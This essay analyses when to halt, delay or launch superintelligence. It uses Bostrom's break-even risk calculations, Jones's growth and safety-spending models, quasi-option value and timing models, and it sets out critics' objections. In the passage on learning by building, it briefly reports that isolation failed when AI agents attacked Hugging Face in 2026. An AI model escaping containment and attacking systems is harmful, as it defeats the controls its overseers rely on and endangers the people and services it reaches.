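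A reassuring safety report might not be enough to end a halt. Suppose a report shows that the risk is practically zero, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the risk is 5% when the report is flawed, the total risk is still about 0.005%, five times the 0.001% limit. Developers would need several independent safety arguments, like those physicists gave for the Large Hadron Collider.

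Such a strict limit is hard to defend if only people alive today count. With 8 billion people, a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction means 80,000 expected deaths, which is fewer than a one-year delay would cause even on the pessimistic estimate of AI medicine. The limit makes more sense for people who think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, or who count future generations. It also requires regulators to estimate a tiny probability very accurately, although precaution was supposed to help when nobody could do that.

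### Whether international law already requires precautions

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to address the risk of human extinction from AI. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which can require governments to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. On their reading, a lack of scientific agreement about AI does not excuse a state from acting.

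They think existing rules leave a gap. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires developers to manage others, but does not directly address extinction. California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A duty under international law would give governments a legal basis for filling the gap without waiting for a new treaty.

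The argument has two weak points. Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, so a court could accept the principle and reject their conclusion. They also rely on the general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero. A nonzero risk is all that the knowledge condition of the catastrophe principle requires, and that condition can support almost any precaution and its opposite. The case is stronger if it rests on the evidence for a plausible mechanism. Even then, a government could meet a duty to regulate by requiring safety tests instead of halting research, unless it had good reason to think that the tests would fail.

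Others doubt that governments need a precautionary principle for dangerous research. *Gain-of-Function Research* recounts the philosopher Steve Clarke's objection to a rule for biological research that could also help people make weapons. The rule would require scientists to take precautions whenever there is serious and credible concern about such misuse. Clarke asks why cost-benefit analysis would not already recommend this, since a proper analysis includes plausible and serious risks. In AI policy, Andreessen goes further and treats delay itself as deadly. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* defends precaution in regulating AI for human genetics, as a general guide that gives human health the benefit of the doubt rather than a formula for making decisions.

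Clarke's objection is convincing when analysts can estimate the risks reasonably well. It is weaker for superintelligence, where an analyst who leaves out an unknown probability in effect treats it as zero. Precaution can prevent that mistake and shift some of the burden of proof onto developers. But when the remedy is as drastic as a long halt, even Steel's rule requires people to weigh the halt's benefits against its harms.

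## Calculating how much risk the benefits can justify

An expected-value calculation usually starts with the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure for AI. We can instead estimate the benefits first and then work out how high the risk would have to be before they stopped justifying it. This break-even risk is useful if it is far from the estimates people actually give. Median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from 0.38% to 10%, so a break-even risk of 50% would settle the question for most people, but one of 3% would not, because it falls within that range.

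Published break-even risks range from zero to more than 90%. Most of the spread comes from disagreements about what counts as a benefit and who receives it.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who decline to play Russian roulette are safe, whereas nobody alive today is safe from death. He prefers to compare it to heart surgery. The patient can refuse surgery and face a small but growing daily risk of death for several more months, or accept a much higher risk on one day for the chance of many healthy years. Whether to accept surgery depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they care about distant years, and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up.

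His simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. After a successful launch, with ageing cured, everyone could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

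(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that 1 − *x* must be greater than 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.029. The break-even risk is therefore about 97%.

For 8 billion people, never launching gives 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years of life. Launching at a 97% risk leaves 240 million survivors on average, who would live 336 billion years in total at 1,400 years each. This total is slightly higher, although 7.76 billion people are expected to die at once.

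The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the hazard rate, or yearly probability of dying, without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. With a constant hazard rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so Bostrom's figures correspond to *m*₀ = 1/40 (2.5% a year) and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 (0.07% a year). If life is as good after the launch as before, *q*₀ and *q*₁ cancel and the formula gives 97% again.

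We can also calculate how much extra life would justify a given risk. At a 10% risk, a successful launch would have to raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 44.4. At the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, it would have to add about two years, and at the superforecasters' 0.38%, about eight weeks. Someone who accepts any of these estimates and cares only about the average lifespan of people alive today therefore needs only a modest medical benefit to prefer launching to a permanent ban.

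In this model, *x* is the probability of human extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, and concludes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. That would require the survivors to get something like the promised 1,400 good years, and it is hard to see why an AI with hostile or indifferent goals would provide them.

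### Why the 97% is fragile

The 97% depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence brought better medicine but did not stop ageing, it might extend the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk would then be

1 − (40 ÷ 60) ≈ 33%.

It also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now, and one a century from now counts about 5% as much. He uses the rate only to represent people's impatience, since the hazard rates already cover the chance that they will die before reaching those years.

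Bostrom uses discounting to find the best launch date and does not give a go/no-go threshold for it, but the value formula in his appendix supplies one. With a constant hazard rate, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is the quality of each year divided by the sum of the hazard rate and the discount rate. At 3%, the 40 years are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years are worth 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6 years. The break-even risk falls to

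1 − (18.2 ÷ 32.6) ≈ 44%.

If life after the launch is twice as good, the 32.6 becomes 65.1 and the break-even risk rises to about 72%. The figures in the right-hand column below are calculated from Bostrom's model in the same way.

| Life after a successful launch | Break-even risk without discounting | Break-even risk at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years, same quality | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |
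| 1,400 years, same quality | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |

It is unclear whether anyone should discount future years of life at all. The greatest-good standard gives no obvious reason to care less about a year of life because it comes later. But most people are impatient, and a calculation about their own interests could reasonably reflect that.

Assuming a constant hazard rate also affects the result when later years are discounted. A hazard rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, about three times the real number. Most people die old, so their remaining years are more certain than the model assumes. If everyone lived exactly 40 more years, a 3% discount rate would make those years worth 23.3 undiscounted years instead of 18.2, and the 44% would fall to about 28%. Actual lifespans vary, so a realistic figure lies between the two.

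Bostrom also considers risk aversion, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even with a bonus of $10,000. He therefore adds a curve under which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, using a value from health economics. That curve lowers the 72% in the go/no-go choice to about 61%, which may still be too high. Without discounting, someone that risk-averse would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, and it's doubtful that many people would accept those odds.

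The model also assumes that every safe launch delivers the full 1,400 years. Suppose instead that a safe launch has only a 1% chance of doing so and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy after a safe launch is then (0.01 × 1,400) + (0.99 × 40) = 53.6 years, and the break-even risk is still 25%. A small chance of an enormous gain dominates the calculation, as in Pascal's mugging. At a 3% discount rate, the same 1% chance justifies a risk of only 0.8%, which is lower than most of the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

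The surgery analogy is persuasive largely because the patient has so little time left. If only expected lifespan matters, a patient with six months to live who could gain ten years should accept any risk of death below 95%. A person with 40 years to live who could gain the same ten should accept a risk of no more than 20%. Some people today are in the heart patient's position, but the average person isn't. The analogy also leaves out that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, whereas the patient's family and country survive a failed operation.

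### Economic growth against a yearly risk of extinction

Longer lives are only one possible benefit. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, supposes that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, compared with the 2% growth that Americans have averaged for 150 years, but would bring a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. Another year of use is worthwhile if

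yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate.

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six years of average consumption at about $40,000 a year. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left-hand side is 6 × 1% = 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should use the AI. With a yearly risk of 2%, it is 12%, so society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones admits that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", but nobody can rule out either, and they lead to opposite decisions.

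Even at a yearly risk of 1%, society should eventually stop. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten, the AI is no longer worth the risk. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with γ (gamma), the curvature of utility.

When γ is 1, every rise of 10% in consumption is equally good, however rich people already are. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains Jones's work, gives the example that going from $50,000 to $55,000 matters exactly as much as going from $5 million to $5.5 million. Well-being then has no ceiling. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling, and people approach it as they get richer. With γ at 2, well-being per year in Jones's model is

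7 − (1 ÷ *c*),

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The average American now scores 6, and someone with unlimited wealth would score 7. All the wealth in the universe could improve that person's life by only a sixth.

The results differ enormously. The table assumes a yearly extinction risk of 1%:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
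|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A utilitarian would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction if γ is 1 and people would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would switch the AI off after less than five years if γ is 2. Jones favours values above 1, as much of the economic literature does, partly because lower values imply that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting lower values, but no observed choice shows how people would value a 55-fold increase in wealth, so the right value of γ for such a gamble is itself speculative.

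Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so a single break-even risk for the whole world hides differences between rich and poor. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth rate, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept only about 0.8%.

### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones's simple model assumes no economic growth without AI, which overstates the benefit of adopting it. His second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year and replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI to lower the death rate.

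The calculation is short when γ is 2. Jones uses a 1% discount rate, after allowing for births, and a 1% yearly death rate, which together reduce the weight of future well-being by 2% a year. Without AI, total well-being per person is

(7 ÷ 0.02) − (1 ÷ 0.04) = 325,

where the 0.04 includes the 2% growth rate. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total becomes

(7 ÷ 0.02) − (1 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 341.7.

The break-even risk is 1 − (325 ÷ 341.7), or 4.9%. If AI immediately brings infinite consumption, the total is 350 and the break-even risk is only 7.1%. If AI instead brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total is (7 ÷ 0.015) − (1 ÷ 0.115) ≈ 458 and the break-even risk is 29%.

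| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Medical progress has this effect because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Both change a person's chance of dying, so limits on how much people can enjoy wealth don't reduce the benefit. This brings his results closer to Bostrom's, and much of the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on medical progress. If AI makes people richer but does little for their health, the break-even risk is between 1.9% and 4.9% for the higher values of γ. That falls among the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so we can't use the calculation to decide whether to proceed. If AI doubles life expectancy, the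 break-even risk is well above every median.

Completed trials of AI-designed drugs are far from showing that AI could double life expectancy, so the 29% figure relies on a benefit as speculative as the harm.

Giving more weight to future generations, by lowering the discount rate, can reduce or increase the risk worth taking, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, a lower discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too and, in the model, the population would grow at a permanently higher rate. Jones shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even without endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year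 and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a utilitarian who adds up well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

This is consistent with the argument in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed, because the two calculations compare different alternatives. Jones compares adopting AI with never having its benefits, whereas "Astronomical Waste" compares having them sooner with having them later and more safely. Someone who holds the total view can therefore accept an enormous risk if the only alternative is to give up the technology, but reject a small one if waiting would remove it.

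Jones mentions two other limits. It may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and only then apply his calculation. His models also treat a 10% chance of human extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

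### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what share of national income would be worth spending to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

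American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Platypus Economics explains where such a figure comes from. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and save one life on average. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 comes to more than 5% of output per person each year.

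Willingness to pay for safety justifies spending only if the spending reduces the risk enough. In the main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade or so, half of which could be eliminated with enough spending, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%, and the best level of spending averaged above 8% of output. In most cases it was worth spending at least 1%, or about $850 per American per year, even without counting future generations.

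The weakest assumption is that spending reduces risk at a known rate. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research lowers the risk of extinction, and Jones finds that spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. But his conclusion does not require a high estimate of the risk, so even people who find the 10% estimates absurd may have reason to support far more safety research.

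A halt can be judged using the same dollar value per life as other safety measures. Suppose that a one-year halt cost Americans 2% of their output, or $1,700 each. At $10 million per life, that would be worth paying if the halt lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.017 percentage points. But in the worked example of AI medicine, a year of delay would also lead to 3.1 million deaths, or about 0.039% of the world's population. Taking both losses into account, a one-year halt would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.056 percentage points, or one in 1,800. With the optimistic estimate of 24.8 million deaths, the required reduction rises to about one in 300. It would be much larger still if those people would otherwise have lived for centuries, as Bostrom assumes.

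These figures are low enough to make a short halt look attractive, but they require an actual reduction in risk.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics. He wrote both papers before the move, and readers can check the arithmetic behind their findings. An AI company has reason to welcome the finding that large risks can be worth taking, but also to dislike the finding that even infinite wealth would not justify a 3% risk.

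### A calculation that favours waiting

Supporters of a pause also use expected value. One of their calculations supposes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034. If humanity waits until 2100 and spends the time on safety research, the chance rises to 70%. Count a good outcome in 2034 as 100 units and a catastrophe as zero. A delay of 66 years means that billions more people die of cancer and old age, but a good future would be so long and so large that the calculation sets this loss at only 1% of its value. The expected values are

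- superintelligence in 2034: 0.50 × 100 = 50
- superintelligence in 2100: 0.70 × 99 = 69.3.

The calculation strongly favours waiting, even though it uses a much higher probability of superintelligence going well than its fiercest critics would. The result is the opposite of Bostrom's because the calculation assumes that future people count, that waiting makes AI safer, and that civilisation survives the wait.

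Whether to count future people makes the biggest difference. If the calculation keeps the 50% and the 70% but counts only people alive in 2034, using Bostrom's lifespans, launching in 2034 gives each of them an expected 0.50 × 1,400 = 700 years. Waiting until 2100 gives each of them an expected 220 years, about 32 before 2100 and 0.19 × 0.70 × 1,400 ≈ 188 afterwards, because only 19% live to see 2100 at Bostrom's constant death rate. Even if waiting removed the danger completely, they would get only about 300. On these assumptions, a 66-year pause is far worse for people who are already alive than launching in 2034.

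But this conclusion is as sensitive to its assumptions as the 97%. At a 3% discount rate, launching in 2034 is worth 16.3 years and waiting until 2100 is worth 18.3, so waiting is better even if later generations don't count. If life after success is twice as good, launching in 2034 is better again, at 32.6 years compared with 18.9. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and count the same people, but still disagree about the pause because one of them discounts the future more or expects a better life afterwards.

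On the total view, waiting until 2100 breaks even if it raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point, from 50% to 50.5% (50 ÷ 0.99). If a pause instead drove the research into secret military programmes and lowered the chance to 45%, waiting would score only 44.6 units and launching early would be better. The 20-point improvement is a guess, supported only by the reasonable expectation that researchers learn more when they have more time.

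The calculation also assumes that civilisation will still be able to build superintelligence in 2100. If it had only a 70% chance of avoiding nuclear war, engineered plagues and other permanent disasters until then, waiting would score 0.70 × 69.3 = 48.5, slightly less than launching in 2034. The two options score the same at a 72% chance. The catastrophe's score of zero is also open to dispute, since Barnett argues that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one. The original result, that waiting scores higher, holds unless such a civilisation would be worth more than about 95 of the 100 units.

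The calculation does not support a permanent halt. It assigns a future without superintelligence a value of about a trillion human lives, and a future where superintelligence succeeds about 100 million times that. On those numbers, an even chance of success or extinction would be far better than giving up superintelligence for good. People who want a permanent ban have to reject either those values or the method.

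### The objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's paper surprised readers who knew him for his work on the value of future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, objects to its exclusive focus on people alive today. Bostrom openly adopts the person-affecting view and leaves other views for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say that they merely follow from one moral perspective. He also finds it telling that Bostrom analysed this perspective first, even though an AI catastrophe might prevent any later work.

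Häggström's more substantial objection is that the paper misrepresents what people want. He expects that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, but it fits Bostrom's own remark that few people would accept the coin flip. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, arguing that the old care about the young and the young about the old, so the effects on timing roughly cancel out. That leaves out concern for generations not yet born, which Häggström himself feels. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and fears that policymakers will take it literally.

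Critics on internet forums attacked the go/no-go model using a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic proposed a deal in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Under the model, this deal is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet most people would find the deal monstrous. The critic added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the deal for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

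Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years, so he built more complicated models. He added that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The killing would also be certain to leave a few people with enormous gains and everyone else with nothing, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

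The reply answers the charge that Bostrom recommends such a deal. It doesn't make the 97% figure a sound guide to policy, because it includes the concession that considerations outside the model can overturn the result. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also weaker than it sounds when the people launching the system know that it will probably kill everyone.

Other critics said the moral view decided the answer in advance, because the calculation will favour a gamble on AI if only people alive today count and only AI can save them from ageing. They also complained that the paper states its conclusions without their conditions. For example, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Bostrom pointed out that the subtitle already says "Existing People". He said that philosophers often work out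 what follows from a view they do not fully accept, and that his earlier papers did the same for the opposite view, which counts everyone who might ever live. The paper also states that its analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

Bostrom correctly says that the assumption is not hidden, since the abstract states it too. But the critics are right about the wording of some conclusions, and a reader who remembers only the surgery analogy could easily miss how much the argument depends on the view behind it.

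Bostrom also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally, and cited the debts they leave to later generations. A critic answered that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Both descriptions can be true, because a government may care mainly about today's voters and still regard extinction as much worse than those voters' deaths.

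Some defenders of the person-affecting view think it can take this into account, because extinction would frustrate many existing people's wish for humanity to continue after they die. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls from 44% to about 28%. Without discounting, it falls only from 97% to 94%, because the prospect of living 1,400 years outweighs almost anything else a person might care about. On this view, whether concern for humanity's future can justify a halt therefore depends heavily on whether people would value those extra centuries as much as the model assumes.

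## Choosing between a halt, a delay and conditions

Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Few real decisions are limited to those two options. A government could let companies build a system but not deploy it, require certain tests first, cap the size of the largest training runs, or stop all work for a year and then reconsider. If we compare only the two extremes, either can look better than it is. Developing AI now may be better than a permanent ban, but a two-year delay could be better than both.

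The case for delay depends on what people expect to learn. A simple expected-value calculation assumes that nobody will know more by the time the decision has to be final. When people expect to know more by then and one of the choices is irreversible, the calculation omits the value of waiting to learn before making that choice.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a study of the development of wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own if a decision-maker can learn more before doing something irreversible. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same in work from that year.

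Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland is worth 100 units for certain. Keeping the forest is worth 200 if its plants contain valuable medicines, which has a 40% chance, and 20 if they don't. The expected value of keeping it is (0.4 × 200) + (0.6 × 20) = 92, so the owner should apparently clear it. But suppose botanists could settle the question within a year, and the lost harvest would cost 10 units. The owner could then keep the forest if they find medicines and clear it if they do not. Waiting is worth

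(0.4 × 200) + (0.6 × 90) = 134.

That is 34 more than the better of the two immediate choices. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls this gain quasi-option value, the form of option value that comes from learning. The gain disappears if there is nothing to learn. If the botanists could not settle the question, the owner would give up a harvest and still have to guess.

Option value does not always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it corrects an error in the usual calculation, and that immediate development can still be right after the correction. If a year's delay cost the owner 70 units instead of 10, waiting would be worth only 98 units, and the owner should clear the forest at once.

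Launching a superintelligence, like clearing the forest, may be impossible to undo, whereas a government that waits this year can still launch next year. This favours delay, but waiting has irreversible effects too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the warming that results from not cutting them can't be reversed. During a pause in AI research, some people would die whom AI might have saved. Option value therefore favours a pause only if people would learn enough during it to make up for those losses.

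### Knowledge that comes only from building

The botanists could study the forest without cutting it down, but some knowledge can be gained only through development. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann call the first case *independent learning* and the second *dependent learning*, and they accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

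They also ask whether only development will provide the information and, if so, how much development it takes. The company may learn nearly everything it needs to know from a few wells, which justifies drilling those wells but not building a whole oil field. They think dependent learning is rarer than its supporters claim, because scientists can usually study environmental damage separately from development.

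AI research involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can develop theories of control and study today's models without building anything more powerful, but they can't examine the behaviour of a system that does not exist. Testing a more capable model in isolation would be the equivalent of drilling an exploratory well. But an exploratory well is much less dangerous than an oil field, whereas one test of a sufficiently capable AI could itself cause the catastrophe. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

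In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended developing technologies in small steps, with designs that people can alter, so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them early. This is good advice for most technologies, but it helps less if the dangerous step is a large one, or if nobody recognises it until after they have taken it.

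Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology sector by sector while society learns how harmful misuse might be. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should lead to slower adoption, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Unregulated firms adopt inefficiently because they do not bear all of that damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

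*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption can be better because they find problems sooner, especially if people can stop using the technology afterwards. Gans also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage research, citing a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to hold more companies liable for faulty products.

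Both results can be right about different harms. People learned that lawyers would submit court filings full of invented cases only after lawyers had chatbots, and courts could deal with the problem once it appeared. Society can't learn from extinction this way, so for existential risk Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth, provided that there is a way to learn about the danger without taking the risk.

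### A simple timing model

A simple model can show how long a delay should last. Suppose that the probability of a launch killing everyone starts at *r*₀ and that safety research reduces it at a steady rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *r*₀e^(−*kt*). Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a hazard rate *m*. To keep the model simple, ignore the value of life before the launch and ask only how likely an average person is to be alive for a successful one. That probability is

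e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*₀e^(−*kt*)).

The first factor shrinks as people die, and the second grows as AI becomes safer. Another year of waiting reduces the risk of the launch by about *k* times its current level. It also gives each person an extra chance *m* of dying before the launch, which costs them something only if the launch would have succeeded. The gain and the loss are equal when

*k* × risk = *m* × (1 − risk),

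so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to *m* ÷ (*k* + *m*).

With Bostrom's hazard rate of 2.5% a year and an initial risk of 50%, the results are as follows.

| Safety progress (*k*) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of living to see a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% (already met) | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
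| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table. When safety research is very slow, waiting exposes people to death from ordinary causes while making AI hardly any safer. When it is very fast, AI soon becomes about as safe as it is worth making, so there is no reason to wait longer. The best wait peaks at 9.3 years, when *k* is about 0.08, so on these assumptions no rate of safety progress can justify a pause of several decades.

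A modest mistake about the launch date does little damage. When *k* is 0.1, launching after 5 or 15 years gives a 61% chance of living to see a success, compared with 64% at the best moment. A mistake about *k* does more damage. People who launch at once because they believe safety research is hopeless have a 50% chance, but if *k* was really 0.5, they could have had 85%. People who wait 9.2 years for progress that never comes have a 40% chance instead of 50%. So if *k* is unknown, there is a good case for waiting a year or two to see whether safety research is working before deciding whether to launch or wait longer.

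In the model, the best wait is much shorter when the initial risk is low. At a 10% risk, the highest of the median estimates, it is about 18 months if *k* is 0.5 and zero if *k* is 0.1. At 5%, it is only about five weeks even if *k* is 0.5. Someone who counts only people alive today and accepts those medians has little reason to support a long pause.

Bostrom uses a fuller version that also counts the years people live before the launch. He measures safety progress as the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. His results for an initial risk of 50% show how much the other assumptions matter:

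| Risk removed per year | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | Also with life twice as good afterwards | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety research is reasonably fast, the best pause is a few years or less in all four versions. If research is slow, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how impatient people are and how good they expect life to become. In the basic model, the best wait can be longer at higher risks. It is 58 years if disaster is 99% likely at the start and research removes 0.1% of the risk each year.

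### The same calculation for humanity as a whole

In 2021, D. Binder published a similar model with a different aim. According to Bostrom, Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against background risks, such as nuclear war, that build up while humanity waits and that a superintelligence could reduce.

The same formula applies to humanity as a whole if *m* is the yearly probability of extinction from other causes. Because that probability is far lower than an individual's yearly risk of death, humanity can wait longer. If it is 0.1% and *k* is 0.1, humanity should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting point of 50%. With the same safety progress, an average person who cares only about their own survival would wait nine years.

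Binder's approach still doesn't support a permanent halt, because a constant background risk would eventually end humanity anyway. But if people learned to prevent nuclear war and pandemics without advanced AI, they could wait far longer to develop it.

The model also shows how safety research can be dangerous. A government that fears destruction in a war may put its own background risk at 1% a year, and it would then launch once the risk from AI fell to 9%. If researchers publish a technique that lowers the risk from 12% to 5%, humanity as a whole should keep waiting, but the frightened government now has a reason to launch. Everyone could end up worse off than if the risk had stayed above 9% and then dropped directly to 1%.

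### Pausing once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers will learn fastest just after a deployable system exists. They can then examine the real system instead of its weaker predecessors, increase its abilities slowly while looking for faults, and use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". It might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast but slowing progress, several years at roughly the old rate, and then a long period in which only fundamental research remains.

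This changes when a pause is most useful. If the simple model starts with a risk of 50% and *k* stays at 0.1 for the five years until the system exists, the risk falls to 30% by then. If *k* then rises to 2 for six months, drops to 0.5 for a year and returns to 0.1, the risk falls to 11% after the first six months and to 7% after the following year. Progress is then too slow to be worth waiting for, so the best pause lasts 18 months. It raises the chance of a successful launch from 70% to 93%, while fewer than 4% of people die during the wait.

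Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, it is best even to accelerate the first stage. In one example, having the system today instead of in five years, with an 18-month pause in either case, raises an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 79% to 86%.

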